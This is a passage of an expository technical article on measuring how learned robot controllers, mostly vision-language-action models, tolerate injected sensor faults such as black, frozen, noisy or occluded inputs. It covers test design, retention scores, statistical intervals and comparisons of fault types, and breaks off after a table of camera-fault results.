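# Fault tolerance of learned robot controllers: testing a trained policy by degrading its sensory input

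## What does it mean for a learned controller to tolerate a sensor fault?

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand, using either reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, or imitation of recorded demonstrations. Sensors eventually develop faults, such as dirty lenses, loose connectors or drifting calibration, but the policy keeps issuing commands based on whatever readings it receives. Its fault tolerance is how well the robot still does its job with faulty sensors. The usual way to measure this is to corrupt the readings deliberately while the policy runs and compare the robot's performance with a run on healthy sensors.

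### The policy and its loop

A robot arm that has to put a mug on a shelf might have one camera overlooking the scene, another on its wrist, and an encoder in each joint that measures the joint's angle. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments on similar arms, with a scene view, a wrist view and proprioception (the robot's sensing of its own state). Their policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

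The observation is everything the policy receives at one time step, which for this arm includes two images and a set of joint angles. The policy computes a command from the observation, the motors move the arm, and the next observation comes from a scene that the arm has changed. Engineers call this a closed loop. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward over an episode. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) uses simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark in which the robot earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so the average return equals the success rate.

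A faulty sensor is a different problem for a robot than for a monitor because the robot's commands affect its later readings. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) corrupted single input channels of models that estimate quantities such as heart rate or battery charge from recorded measurements, where a wrong estimate doesn't change the next measurement. But when a fault leads a robot to move its arm wrongly, every later reading, even from healthy sensors, is taken from wherever the arm ended up. *Optimization algorithm for feedback and feedforward policies towards robot control* (Kobayashi and Yoshizawa, 2022) demonstrates this on a physical robot that had to travel forward along a line with the help of a printed marker. When marker detection failed, the policy that steered by this signal drifted to the side, while another policy that didn't use the signal kept going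 forward.

A temporary fault can make a policy fail even after the fault has ended. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot's joint was locked for a number of steps and then released. The longer the lock had lasted, the less often the policy completed the task, although the robot worked normally after the release. This was a joint fault, but a bad sensor reading that lasts long enough could carry an arm just as far from the situations its training covered.

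### Acting on incomplete evidence

Even when every sensor is healthy, the observation doesn't capture the full state of the world. The scene camera does not show the far side of the mug, and the wrist camera shows nothing behind the gripper. This is called partial observability, and its standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Because the true state is hidden in a POMDP, the best a controller can do, as Noronha and Liang explain, is infer a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over the possible states, from the history of its observations and actions. A policy without memory can use only the current observation.

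A sensor fault shrinks the evidence further. Noronha and Liang model an intermittent loss with a switch m(t), which equals 1 when the observation o(t) gets through and 0 when it does not. The policy then receives

m(t) · o(t) + (1 − m(t)) · 0,

that is, the true observation or a row of zeros. The formula contains no separate signal that the reading is missing. An encoder that reports an angle of zero because its cable has come out delivers exactly the number that a joint resting at zero would deliver, and a policy can tell the cases apart only from its other inputs or from what came before.

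How much those other inputs help depends on redundancy, the presence of the same useful information in more than one input. If the wrist camera goes black after the gripper has closed on the mug, the encoders still measure the position of the hand, but they do not detect whether the mug has started to slip. If no remaining input contains the missing information, no policy can recover it, however well trained, and some loss of performance is unavoidable.

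### From fault to failure

Reliability engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and then becomes active. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* calls the step from fault to error "activation", the step from error to failure "propagation", and the step from one part's failure to a fault in the larger system around it "causation".

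A loose connector behind the arm's wrist camera is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as the contact holds. When the arm swings and the contact opens, black frames arrive, and the black image in the policy's input is an error. If the scene camera and the encoders supply enough information to finish the task, the error does not become a failure; Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never do. Otherwise the gripper misses the object and the robot fails at its task. The camera's manufacturer would already count the black frame as a failure, because a camera's service is to deliver pictures, but for the robot it is a fault.

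Work on sensors uses these terms more loosely. In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the output signal when nothing is wrong with the thing being measured. Avižienis and colleagues would call that deviation an error. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) widen the term further to include rain on a lens, because it corrupts the image. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, the rain is not a fault, because the camera still works as designed. A policy receives the same damaged image whatever the cause, and tests of learned policies mostly follow the broad usage, in which a sensor fault is any departure of a signal from what a working, unobstructed sensor would deliver.

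Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. Whether a controller is tolerant therefore depends on its specification. An arm that puts a mug on the shelf but knocks over a glass on the way has failed only if the specification also prohibits knocking things over. Their framework also allows for partial failure, in which a system enters a degraded mode, such as working slowly, but still provides some of its functions.

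### Kinds of sensor fault

Balaban and colleagues sort aerospace sensor faults into bias, drift, scaling (the reading is too large or too small by some factor), noise and hard faults, in which the output sticks at one level. Brandt and colleagues note that a separate survey of wireless sensor networks produced much the same list, and infer that the types follow from the physics of the sensing element and recur across applications. Avram, Zhang and Campbell describe bias and noise in the motion sensors of small drones. Cameras also have faults that cannot occur in a sensor that outputs a single number, such as mud obscuring part of the image. Data links add delay, which *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection framework for robot arms controlled by language models, treats as a separate class.

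The table lists seven types of sensor fault that matter for the arm. In it, x(t) is the reading a healthy sensor would give at time t, and y(t) is what the policy receives.

| Fault | What arrives | A physical cause | Cause described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | y(t) = 0; from a camera, a black frame (blackout) | A hand or nearby object blocks the camera | Suh and colleagues |
| Freeze | y(t) = x(t₀) at every time after the fault begins at t₀ | A communication failure stops the updates, and the last frame stays in place | Suh and colleagues |
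| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b, with b constant | Incorrect calibration | Balaban and colleagues |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + b(t), with b changing over time | Long exposure to heat alters the material of the sensor | Balaban and colleagues |
| Noise | y(t) = x(t) + a random term | Vibration of a gyroscope or accelerometer | Avram and colleagues |
| Delay | y(t) = x(t − τ), a reading τ seconds old | Slow communication or dropped frames | *Alpha* |
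| Partial occlusion | The true image in some regions, the obstruction in the rest | Raindrops, mud or insects on the lens | Possenti and colleagues |

Any of these faults may be permanent, transient or intermittent. Papers use the names less consistently than the table suggests. Balaban and colleagues use "noise" to mean a random series that replaces the signal, while Brandt and colleagues add the random term to the signal, which is a much milder fault. The hard fault of Brandt and colleagues fixes a channel at a set level, up to three standard deviations from its average, whereas a frozen encoder holds a value that was correct a moment ago. An injected fault can also fall short of its specification. *Alpha* specified camera delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but its store of past images did not reach back far enough, so the images were equally stale in every run, with a position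 error of 2.5 centimetres.

Some types of fault are also easier to notice than others. A black frame looks unlike any normal input, so a simple brightness check would catch it. But Brandt and colleagues warn that corrupted readings can also stay within their valid range and mislead systematically. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, for example, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) commanded a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, to walk at half a metre per second. They added a constant 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) to the gyroscope's reading of how fast the body was turning. The robot failed to walk as commanded in all 16 episodes.

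### Coping unaided, or detecting the fault

Control engineers have mostly handled faults by adding separate systems around the controller. *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds the component responsible, and recovery retunes the controller or switches to a different controller or a backup sensor. Many schemes use a mathematical model of the robot to predict each sensor reading, and treat a sensor as faulty when the gap between prediction and measurement (the residual) exceeds a threshold.

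Baioumy and colleagues simulated a two-joint arm with encoders and a camera, and froze the first joint's encoder eight seconds into the run. A controller with no provision for faults kept blending the frozen encoder's readings with those of the healthy camera, and the arm settled in a posture that suited neither. The mean squared error of its position estimate for the affected joint was 0.0036. A scheme that detected the fault and cut the encoder's weight to zero reduced the error to about 0.000006. The group's own method gradually lowers a sensor's weight as its readings diverge from the controller's estimate. It reduced the error to about 0.00005 and needs no preset threshold, but it does not signal that a fault has occurred.

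An occlusion test measures only passive tolerance, the ability of an unchanged controller to withstand a fault. The tester hides part of the observation, leaves the policy unchanged, and records how much its output or performance changes. No monitor intervenes and no backup takes over. A policy with memory may have learned to discount a signal that stops making sense, and this counts as passive tolerance because the skill is part of the policy.

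Ziegler and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, since they tested one walking policy with and without an external monitor. With a faulty sensor and no monitor, the policy walked successfully in 259 of 640 simulated episodes. The monitor had no access to the policy's internals. It used a simple model of the policy's commands to find the sensor whose readings were pushing those commands away from the normal gait, and corrected that sensor's input before it reached the policy. This raised the count to 382 without changing the policy's parameters. An occlusion test of this policy would give the result without the monitor, 259. When the experimenters told the repair routine which sensor was faulty, the robot walked in 451 episodes. Some of the remaining failures may not be due to sensors, because half of the episodes included a shove.

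The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. The experiments used a single policy in simulation, and the group had picked some of the faults after seeing how well an early version of the method diagnosed them. In a version of the experiment that diagnosed each fault from earlier recordings, success rose from 32% to 76% on those faults and from 47% to 60% on the others.

Passive tolerance can leave a fault undetected, a drawback that a performance score doesn't measure. Possenti and colleagues observe that methods which combine several sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it. If an arm works well with a dead wrist camera, the technician has no reason to inspect that camera, and if the scene camera fails next, the arm has no working camera.

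### Where the test comes from

The occlusion test derives most directly from fault injection, the deliberate introduction of a fault to see how a system responds. Engineers adopted fault injection partly because natural examples were scarce. Balaban and colleagues noted that few recorded sensor faults existed and that a chosen fault was hard to produce in real hardware, so they simulated faults and inserted them into experimental data. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, applied the method to learned systems. They listed the ways a vehicle camera can fail, wrote software to generate the corresponding images, and fed these to six object detectors and to a self-driving agent in a simulator. A misread image changed what the camera recorded next only in the tests with the driving agent.

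The practice of hiding part of an input to learn what a network uses comes from the study of image classifiers. A researcher covers one patch of a photograph at a time and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. A steep fall indicates that the answer depended on that patch. Lesion studies alter the controller itself. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from the abilities an animal loses when that region is damaged. Similarly, researchers who work on artificial neural controllers delete units, connections or inputs and run the robot again.

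These origins lead to different choices of fault. A safety engineer wants a signal that real hardware could deliver, while someone who wants to know what a policy relies on can use a picture that no broken camera would produce. Suh and colleagues tested both kinds of fault. They used black and frozen frames to represent blocked lenses and interrupted links. In other runs, they made the robot's fingers or the objects on the table invisible to one camera but kept both solid in the simulation. No hardware fault would do this, but it isolates the part of the image that the policy was using.

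## How is the test run and scored?

The tester freezes the policy, measures its nominal performance (how well it does with all sensors working), and writes down exactly what the fault will be. The tester then runs healthy and faulty episodes from the same initial states and compares the results. The main difficulties are keeping everything except the fault the same and telling a real loss in performance from chance variation.

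### Freezing the policy and defining the fault

The tester keeps the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, fixed during the test. A policy that went on learning could adapt to the fault, and the score would then mix tolerance with adaptation. Other settings have to stay fixed too. Many robot policies predict several commands at once, and the robot executes some of them before the policy receives its next observation. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) varied the number executed per observation for a VLA called X-VLA, without retraining it. With no fault added, X-VLA completed 21.9% of its tasks when it executed two commands per observation and 60.4% when it executed sixteen. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats a change in control rate or observation history as a change in the system under evaluation.

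The tester has to measure nominal performance on their own set-up, since a published score may reflect other settings. Nominal performance also varies from run to run. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, point out that closed-loop simulations do not repeat exactly. *WorldToken* (2026) reports this variation for 50 policies, each evaluated three times on the same episodes with the same random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). The gap between a policy's highest and lowest success rates had a median of 1.39 percentage points and a maximum of 4.09. Measuring nominal performance twice therefore shows how large an apparent loss can be when there is no fault.

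A fault model is the exact rule that defines the fault, specifying which signal changes, how, when, for how long and how severely. For the arm that puts a mug on a shelf, a complete fault model might replace every wrist-camera image with a black frame from the moment the gripper comes within 18 centimetres of the mug until the episode ends. A label such as "camera noise" leaves out most of these details. Zhang and colleagues used two settings for their sensor-noise fault, one with random noise of standard deviation 24 and 8% of the image hidden, the other with 36 and 16%. The success rate of one policy, MolmoAct2, differed by 31.6 points between the settings, although the task instances also differed, which may account for part of the gap.

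### Matched episodes

Starting the healthy and faulty episodes from the same initial states ensures that the mug doesn't stand in easier places in one group. Two runs from the same start can still drift apart before the fault begins, for instance because the policy picks its commands partly at random. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first run an episode without the fault and record every command. They then restore the initial state and replay the commands until the gripper first comes near a designated object, such as the one it has to grasp. At that moment they introduce the fault, which lasts until the episode ends, and the policy controls the rest of the run. The two runs match up to that moment, so comparing them isolates the fault's effect.

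LIBERO-MAX contains 8,000 such pairs, built on simulated tabletop tasks from a collection called LIBERO, and tests 14 policies on all of them. Two of its eight types of change affect the camera images, because either the camera shifts or sensor noise begins. The other six alter the scene, for example by moving the target, changing the lighting or adding clutter. The reference runs are not always fully healthy either, because the tasks come from collections that already vary things like the viewpoint or the robot's starting pose, so the loss is the effect of one further change.

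Each pair has one of four outcomes. The table gives the counts for the policy with the highest success rate after the change and for SmolVLA, a small VLA that had the lowest.

| Policy | Succeeded in both runs | Succeeded only without the change | Succeeded only with the change | Failed in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 5,091 | 1,336 | 264 | 1,309 |
| SmolVLA | 916 | 1,170 | 287 | 5,627 |

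MolmoAct2's success rate fell 13.4 points, from 80.3% to 66.9%. To check whether such a drop could be chance, Zhang and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which counts only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Here, 1,336 pairs went from success to failure and 264 went from failure to success. If the change had no effect, both directions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would be practically impossible.

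Pairing also reduces the number of episodes needed. The counts for MolmoAct2 imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.48 points on its loss. Two independent sets of 8,000 episodes with the same success rates would give about 0.69 points, so an unpaired test would need roughly twice as many episodes for the same precision. To get this benefit, the tester must keep the outcome of every episode. Jiang and colleagues found that most papers publish only an average score. From those averages, they could prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed new best results on LIBERO.

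In some pairs, the gripper never gets close enough to the object to trigger the fault. The fault took effect in roughly 88 to 97% of pairs, depending on the policy. Zhang and colleagues keep the remaining pairs in the score, because dropping them would mean testing each policy on a different set of tasks, determined by how that policy behaved.

The result can depend on when a fault begins as well as on the fault itself. In a separate experiment with 1,000 cases, the group shifted the camera either before the first observation or partway through the approach. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the original view, 1.3% with the view shifted from the start and 12.4% with the shift partway through. For π0.5, another VLA, the figures were 79.5%, 51.3% and 55.3%. When the fault comes late, the robot keeps the progress it has already made. A third policy, HiMem-WAM, succeeded in 72.5% of cases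 without the late shift and 72.6% with it, but 66 cases turned from success to failure and 67 went the other way. The averages don't show these reversals, some of which may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

### From returns to scores

Write J for the average return over a set of episodes. J_nominal is the return with healthy sensors, J_fault the return under the fault, and J_random the return of a policy that issues random commands. The loss can then take three forms:

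- absolute loss = J_nominal − J_fault
- retained performance = J_fault / J_nominal
- normalised retention = (J_fault − J_random) / (J_nominal − J_random)

A hypothetical walking robot's policy scores 900 with healthy sensors, while random commands score 100. The tester disables one sensor at a time.

| Sensor lost | Return | Absolute loss | Retained performance | Normalised retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
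| Joint encoder | 700 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Inertial sensor | 200 | 700 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| Camera | 860 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The robot keeps 22% of its return without its inertial sensor, which measures the body's rotation and acceleration, but random commands would have earned half of that. Normalised retention subtracts the return from random commands, so a score of 0 means no better than random and 1 means no loss.

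Normalised retention also doesn't depend on constants the designers add to the reward. If they added a bonus of 1,000 to every episode, the robot would behave as before, but retained performance without the inertial sensor would jump from 0.22 to 0.63 (1,200 divided by 1,900). Normalised retention would stay at 0.125. The score can fall below zero, when degraded input makes the policy do worse than random commands, and it becomes unstable when nominal performance is barely above random, because the denominator is close to zero. On a task such as shelving a mug, where the robot either succeeds or fails, random commands almost never succeed, so normalised retention is practically the same as retained performance.

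Absolute and relative losses in success rate can rank policies in opposite orders. Of the 14 policies in LIBERO-MAX, SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points, 11.0 compared with 13.4 for MolmoAct2. But SmolVLA succeeded in only 26.1% of cases before the changes, and the changes turned 56.1% of those successes into failures, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2. SmolVLA's retained performance is about 0.58, which overstates how many of its original successes it kept, because the ratio also counts the 287 cases it solved only after the change.

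The invented robot copes well with losing either of two sensors but fails almost completely when it loses the third. Its mean normalised retention over the three sensors is 0.61, which would look like a moderate weakness if reported alone. The failure is clear from the worst case, 0.125. Fast-WAM, another policy in LIBERO-MAX, is a real example. It lost 18.0 points on average over all eight types of change, but sensor noise alone cut its success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

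A mean also depends on which faults the tester lists and how much weight each gets. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on 22 equally weighted perturbations, ten of them visual and two in the environment. Vision therefore counts five times as much as the environment in the overall score. They note that a site with frequent communication delays would need different weights. If 80% of the faults on the invented robot were camera failures, 15% encoder failures and 5% failures of the inertial sensor, its expected retention after a fault would be 0.88, while its worst-case retention would still be 0.125.

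When a fault can be mild or strong, a single score gives only one point on the curve of performance against severity. Zhang and colleagues measured such a curve for X-VLA with the camera shifted from the start. At 0, 25, 50 and 100% of the full shift, success was 68.2%, 36.0%, 7.0% and 1.3%. Testing only the full shift would not have shown that half of it already causes nearly all the loss. Averaging over severity levels loses information, just as averaging over sensors does. Under defocus blur in LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 retains 34% of its success on average, but its success rate falls from 72.5% at the mildest level to 27.0% and then to zero.

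### How many episodes are enough

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 9 of 10 healthy episodes and 6 of 10 faulty ones. The apparent loss is 30 points, but another 20 episodes could easily give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would include the true success rate about 95% of the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the Wilson interval, a common choice for success rates. For k successes in n episodes, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

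[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Nine successes in ten give an interval of 60 to 98%, and six in ten give 31 to 83%. These intervals overlap widely, so ten episodes per condition can't establish that the success rate fell. No successes in ten give 0 to 28%, so even a policy that failed every time under a fault might succeed in a quarter of future attempts. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian method, which starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely and updates it with the results. For nine successes in ten, this gives nearly the same interval, about 59 to 98%.

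Running more episodes narrows the range slowly. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 attempts per task on a physical robot, and 25 successes in 30 still leave a range of 66 to 93%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks, which gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Comparing two success rates takes more trials, and according to *Physical AI*, an experimenter needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, repeats a warning from earlier work that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

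Both surveys describe ways to reduce the number of trials. A sequential test checks the evidence as results arrive, corrects for the repeated checks, and stops once the evidence is sufficient. *Physical AI* cites one that needs up to 32% fewer trials. A graded score gives credit for partial progress, such as grasping the mug without shelving it, so it provides more information per episode than a binary score. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, establishing a difference takes 80 trials with binary scores and 18 with continuous ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines both methods in a procedure validated on simulated and physical robots.

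These calculations assume that episodes are independent, but often they aren't, because episodes on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In the camera experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated that X-VLA did 11.1 points better with the late shift than with the early one. Treating cases as independent gave an interval of 9.2 to 13.1 points, while resampling whole tasks gave a wider interval of 6.4 to 17.0. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that support for a claim about new objects depends on how many objects are tested, and that repeated trials with the same object add little. By the same logic, a claim about dirty lenses in general needs tests with many different patterns of dirt.

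*RoboSeed* (2026) uses the opposite design, running one policy once on each of 1,601 variants with sensor noise, and reports a 90.2% success rate. The average is precise, but a single run can't show whether a variant always fails or fails one time in ten.

Measuring rare events takes the most episodes. If a robot does harm in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance of seeing no harm in 150 independent episodes is (1 − p)^150, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.02. So 150 episodes without harm are still consistent with a harm rate near 2%. The upper bound on the harm rate is roughly 3/n after n episodes without harm, so lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such episodes.

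### One trained policy or the training method

A confidence interval over episodes describes one set of weights. Training the same network again on the same data with a different random seed produces a different policy, which may respond differently to a fault. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) notes that a Wilson interval for one policy's trials does not measure variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues state the same limit for the intervals in LIBERO-MAX.

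The second kind of variation, between training runs, can be large. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes four versions of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations and each run ten times on a low-cost physical arm. The arm failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the ten episodes, a spread that chance would produce about once in a thousand times. Another type of policy, ACT, varied no more between training runs than chance would explain. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), success rates averaged over twelve simulated tasks had a standard deviation of at most 1.74 points across three training runs. Averaging may hide larger swings on single tasks, but the contrast suggests that testers should measure this variation for their own policy rather than rely on a published figure.

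Nominal success is also an incomplete guide because the effect of a disturbance can vary between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes perturbation tests on policies that reason before they act. Three training runs with the same objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant on its own, but one was in the opposite direction to the other two. This was not a sensor test, but a sensor test could produce the same result. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) shows how to report uncertainty across both training runs and episodes when observations arrive late or go missing. One design had a success rate of 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across three training runs, and the paper gives the intervals for episodes separately.

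A company that plans to install one particular set of weights can concentrate on running many episodes with those weights. Testing a claim that a training method produces fault-tolerant policies requires several training runs, with the run as the unit of analysis. *Physical AI* mentions a popular summary for such data, the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and so reduces the effect of outliers. In a fault test, however, the discarded lowest quarter may contain the one training run that collapses.

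### Picking the worst of many conditions

The worst case is often the most useful number, but it is also the most biased. If 20 faults each leave a policy with a true success rate of 80%, and a tester runs ten episodes per fault, some faults will score lower by chance. The lowest of the 20 results will average about 5.5 successes in ten, so the fault that looks worst will appear to lower the success rate by about 25 points more than it does. With 100 episodes per fault, the lowest result would still average about 72%.

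Corrections for multiple comparisons limit false alarms about whether a difference exists by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Zhang and colleagues apply one, the Holm correction, when they compare policies with each other. It doesn't correct the estimated size of the largest loss. The simplest way to correct that estimate is to use the first round only to choose the worst condition, then run that condition again with new episodes and report the second result. This corrects the bias from picking the worst of the listed faults, but it can't reveal a worse fault that the tester left out.

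### When success rises with severity

Chen and colleagues ran each LIBERO-MOR perturbation at three severity levels, with 200 episodes per level (40 tasks with five seeds each). Success rates sometimes rose as a fault got stronger, usually by a few percentage points. For example, when the group compressed the camera images more heavily, the success rate of the policy GR00T-N1.7 went from 61.5% at the mildest level to 67.0% at the next. Chance is enough to explain this rise, because the difference between two such rates has a standard error of nearly five points if the episodes are treated as independent.

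Chance does not explain the largest rise in success under a stronger perturbation. As Chen and colleagues placed one, three and then five irrelevant objects on the table, the success rate of π0.5 rose from 75.5% to 82.0% to 93.0%. The Wilson intervals for the first and last levels are about 69 to 81% and 89 to 96%, and the gap of 17.5 points is almost five standard errors. Picking out this curve from 154 combinations of policy and perturbation because it is extreme tends to exaggerate the gap, but the largest of 154 chance differences would usually be less than three standard errors. Three other policies also improved at both steps. The extra objects change the scene and are not a sensor fault, so the result doesn't show that a stronger sensor fault can help a robot.

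Chen and colleagues suggest that tasks may interact with particular perturbations, or that a disturbance may happen to push the robot onto a better path. Their results also point to a possible problem with the baseline. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of the clean episodes, but in only 74.5% with the mildest image compression, a JPEG quality of 90, which is hard to notice by eye. The mildest noise, brightness and shadow settings all gave 74.0%. It would be odd for four different alterations to lower the success rate by almost the same amount. In LIBERO-MAX, changing the lighting mid-task barely affected π0.5's success rate, although that experiment used different execution settings and introduced the change later.

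The policy may be that sensitive to any alteration, or the perturbed runs may differ from the clean ones in some way besides the perturbation. A tester could distinguish these explanations by running the fault-injection software with its strength set to zero and checking whether the success rate matches the clean one. Chen and colleagues report no such zero-severity control. Until someone runs it, comparisons between severity levels in LIBERO-MOR are safer to rely on than the losses measured against clean performance.

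Even those comparisons require a severity scale that changes only one thing, but the scale for missing proprioception changes both how often readings are lost and what replaces them. At the mildest level, each reading has a 10% chance of being replaced by the previous value, so it briefly freezes. At the two stronger levels, each reading has a 50% or 100% chance of being replaced by zero. A drop in performance between the first and second levels could therefore come from either change.

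## Do missing, frozen and noisy signals do the same damage?

Missing, frozen and noisy signals do different amounts of damage, and which does the most depends on the policy, the sensor and how long the fault lasts. Briefly freezing the camera image is almost harmless in one set of experiments, but freezing it for a whole episode is the worst fault in another. The damage also depends on what the policy receives in place of the lost reading.

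### What takes the place of a missing reading

A trained network usually has a fixed set of inputs, and each needs a value at every time step. A tester who wants to remove a reading therefore has to replace it with something else, such as zeros, the sensor's average, its last value, random numbers or, for a camera, a black frame. Zero is a valid angle for a joint, and the average puts the joint in the middle of its usual range. The last value is correct at first but becomes wrong as the robot moves. A black frame resembles nothing in ordinary training data, so training has done little to shape how the policy responds to it.

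Blacking out parts of an image can distort a classifier's output, an effect researchers call missingness bias. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on the results. Its answers soon changed, even when the least relevant patches were covered first. They shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out irrelevant regions of a brain scan in which a classifier had found a tumour. The classifier changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

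Both groups measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer c on masked images, p′(c), with how often it does so on intact ones, p(c):

bias = Σ p′(c) · log(p′(c) / p(c)), summed over all answers.

The result is zero if masking leaves the mix of answers unchanged. Changing the fill colour does not remove the problem. Jain and colleagues ranked regions by how much they mattered to ResNet-50, using eight fill colours, and the rankings agreed little better than random ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that filling a region with its average value doesn't necessarily remove information, because the network can respond to the pattern of the filled area.

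The performance loss in an occlusion test can therefore have two parts, one from the missing information and one from the policy's reaction to what replaces it. Suh and colleagues provide an example of the second. With the wrist camera black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of episodes. When they hid only the objects from that camera, it succeeded in 2.7%. For GR00T, the other VLA they tested, the rates were 8.0% and 0%. The edited picture contains more correct information than a black one, but it probably did more damage because it looks like a normal view of an empty table. Over the first 105 steps, π0.5's arm was touching something other than its target 9.5% of the time with the objects hidden, compared with 1.2% with the image black.

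Some networks allow a tester to leave an input out. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a separate token, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens of the hidden patches, and the classifier's answers stayed related to the photograph. Suh and colleagues did something similar when π0.5's scene camera was frozen, blocking the rest of the network from using that camera's tokens. The success rate rose from 1.3% to 47.3% for the publicly released version, but fell from 25.3% to 18.0% for a version they had fine-tuned. A policy that was never trained with a camera missing may respond badly even when the input is properly removed.

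### Zeros and noise

Chen and colleagues tested both lost and noisy proprioception. The table gives success rates at the strongest settings they tested, with 200 episodes per entry. The standard deviation of the noise is 5 centimetres in position and 15 degrees in rotation for the hand pose, and 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) for the joints.

| Policy | All proprioception set to zero | Noise in the hand's pose | Noise in the joint angles |
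|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-VLA | 0.5% | 32.5% | 62.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.5% | 11.5% | 57.0% |
| π0.5 | 70.5% | 31.0% | 72.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 64.5% | 16.5% | 60.5% |

Zeroed sensor readings almost completely disable the first two policies. The other two do about as well with zeroed readings as they did at the mildest setting, which replaced one reading in ten with the previous value.

For π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, adding noise to the hand position seems to do more damage than replacing it with zeros, but the π0.5 result is hard to explain. Suh and colleagues note that the released LIBERO version of π0.5 does not use proprioception, and Chen and colleagues list a version with nearly the same name. A policy that ignores proprioception would be unaffected by either zeros or noise in those readings. Chen and colleagues classify the zeros as a change to the sensor and the noise as a change to the robot's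 state, so the noise may affect more than the reading. The comparison between zeros and noise is uncertain until someone checks whether it does.

Camera noise did much less damage than covering part of the image. When Chen and colleagues raised the pixel noise from its mildest to its strongest level, π0.5's success rate fell from 74.0% to 70.0%. When they increased the covered area from 10% to 40% of the image, it fell from 62.0% to 21.5%. Random errors in neighbouring pixels tend to cancel out when a network combines them, whereas covering a region removes all the information in it. Some policies are more sensitive to noise, such as UniVLA, whose success rate fell from 57.0% to 35.0%.

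### Black cameras and frozen cameras

Suh and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of missing and outdated images. They trained π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception, then tested them on a simulated arm that carries out 20 commands per second. One camera at a time went black or froze until the episode ended. The next table pools three groups of LIBERO tasks (Spatial, Object and Goal), with 450 episodes per condition and every fault present from the start.

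| Policy | Proprioception | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 | No | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | Yes | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | No | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

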